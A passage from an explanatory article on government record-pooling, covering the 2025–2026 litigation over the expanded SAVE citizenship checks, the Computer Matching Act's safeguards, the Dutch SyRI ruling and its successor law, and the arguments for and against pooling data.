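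Part of the ruling concerns a duty to announce changes, a remedy already in US law. The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice and invite comments at least 30 days before it puts records to a new use. The agencies ignored this requirement for five months. The new SAVE went live on 22 May 2025, and Homeland Security published its notice on 31 October. The changes took effect the same day, before anyone could comment. Internal documents had already described SAVE as "not in compliance".

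The judge did not decide whether the records were accurate enough to satisfy the Privacy Act, because her other findings made that unnecessary. The plaintiffs won mainly on procedure and on who may see the data. A government could fix both problems with a new statute and a timely notice, without updating the outdated citizenship codes.

The government then asked higher courts to suspend the ruling. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 4 September in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 25 September in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting. According to NPR, the majority reasoned that the ruling blocked individual checks that the law permits even shortly before an election.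 Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens. States may therefore use the enlarged SAVE until the appeal and any further Supreme Court review are over.

### Did the Computer Matching Act hold?

Congress had tried to settle such questions in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Besides the written agreements and Data Integrity Boards, the Act contains three safeguards for the person whose record produced a match:

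- *Independent verification.* The agency must investigate and confirm the information before it acts against the person. For a match about money, this includes whether she really had the income and could use it. A board may waive the step for certain simple data that it has high confidence in.
- *Notice.* The agency must tell her what it found and how she can contest it.
- *Time.* It must wait until the programme's own deadline for a reply has passed, or 30 days if there is none.

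HMRC's first rollout would have failed all three. Its second, with a payroll check at the start and a month to reply, looks much more like what the American law has required since the 1980s.

The Act was less help to voters, because it defines a matching programme mainly by reference to federal benefits, debts arising from them and federal staff records, none of which covers voting. The League of Women Voters (2026) argued that the agencies had still breached the Act's requirements, but the judge did not decide that claim. Texas gave voters something like the Act's notice and 30 days to respond, but it left verification to the voters themselves, at least for the four in the case. A voter who missed the letter lost her registration even though no one had confirmed that she was a foreigner.

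The Act also provides that nothing in it authorises a national data bank that combines different agencies' records. This does not prohibit such a data bank, so an agency can look for authority in other laws. Homeland Security claimed to have found it in two immigration laws, but Judge Sooknanan disagreed.

Even within its own field, the Act's record is modest. The GAO reviewed the first years of the Data Integrity Boards and concluded in 1993 that the Act had done little to improve agencies' decisions or the analyses behind them. This isn't surprising, since the boards are made up mostly of insiders. The Act's verification and notice rules are probably stronger, because they protect the person even when the board has approved a bad match.

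### SyRI and the law that followed

Under a specific statute, the Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and inspectorates combine their data about people in a chosen area to look for fraud. The rules listed 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. A separate body replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran a risk model. It then restored the names of people with high scores and passed them on for further examination.

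On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people SyRI reported as a risk could check how the model worked. Those people did not automatically learn that they had been reported. The judges also saw a danger of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

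SyRI gave its operators extensive information about a district's residents, but outsiders could learn almost nothing about the system. The court based its judgment largely on this lack of transparency, so the case is a better guide to system visibility than the SAVE ruling. The SyRI judgment did not forbid agencies to link records under a law with stronger safeguards.

Parliament later passed the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, a law on data processing by partnerships, which took effect in 2025. It covers four kinds of partnership, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime in the regions, and people with overlapping care and safety problems. Critics called the bill "Super SyRI", and the data protection authority (AP) advised the Senate in 2021 to reject it.

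The law addresses several of the court's complaints. A person must be involved before a partnership passes on the results of an automated analysis, and the partnership must explain its patterns and indicators to the public. Each partnership has a committee that advises on lawfulness, and must undergo privacy audits and publish annual reports. These provisions make it easier to learn what the partnerships do. But privacy audits mainly check whether partnerships handle data properly, so a partnership could pass every audit without anyone counting how many of its suspicions were mistaken.

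### The case for pooling

Supporters of pooling can point out that when two agencies keep separate records, late updates can leave a Dutch pensioner or a Universal Credit claimant short of money. If both agencies read the same current record, these errors disappear, and a correction has to be made only once.

Pooling also spares honest people paperwork, as HMRC argued about its travel data. Without SAVE or something like it, a state that wants to check citizenship must either trust everyone or ask everyone for papers. SAVE can confirm most voters' citizenship without asking them to do anything.

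The savings from pooling records can be large, as HMRC's estimates suggest. The same combined records could also find people who are entitled to a benefit but have never claimed it. Governments have chosen to use pooling more to catch overpayments than to find these people.

### The case against pooling

A shared record removes errors caused by out-of-date copies, but not errors caused by using data for a purpose its owner didn't maintain it for. The Social Security code was out of date in the original file because the agency that kept it didn't need it to decide who may vote. Pooling gave officials in 26 states direct access to the code, so an error that had been harmless in a pension file could now lead to someone losing her voter registration.

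Pooling records also concentrates power. When each agency holds its own records, an official who wants to misuse them has to persuade several others, any of whom may refuse. POGO, a campaigning group, argues that the silos order ignores good practice in data security and helps the administration pursue deportations at the expense of privacy. The worry about misuse doesn't depend on which party is in office, because whoever controls the pool next inherits all of it.

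Shared data also gets used for purposes other than the one it was collected for. People gave Social Security their details to work and draw a pension. Homeland Security used those details to check voters, and Texas used the results to refer people for investigation. NPR reports that the administration has also been compiling lists of adult citizens in every state. Each step made some sense to the officials who took it, but nobody had asked the people whose details were used. Some of them might have corrected their files if they had known.

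Pooling helps most when a record means the same thing to everyone who reads it, such as a date of death, and least when it records a judgement or was collected for another purpose. For the second kind, agencies can often ask each other narrow questions instead of pooling records. The municipality could ask the tax agency whether a tenant earned more than she declared and receive only a yes or no. The tax agency would keep her wage history and know who had asked and why. However, the officer can't see the reason for a "yes". If the 150 a month is a pension contribution, the answer is the same as it would be for a hidden job, and somebody still has to ask the tenant for a payslip.
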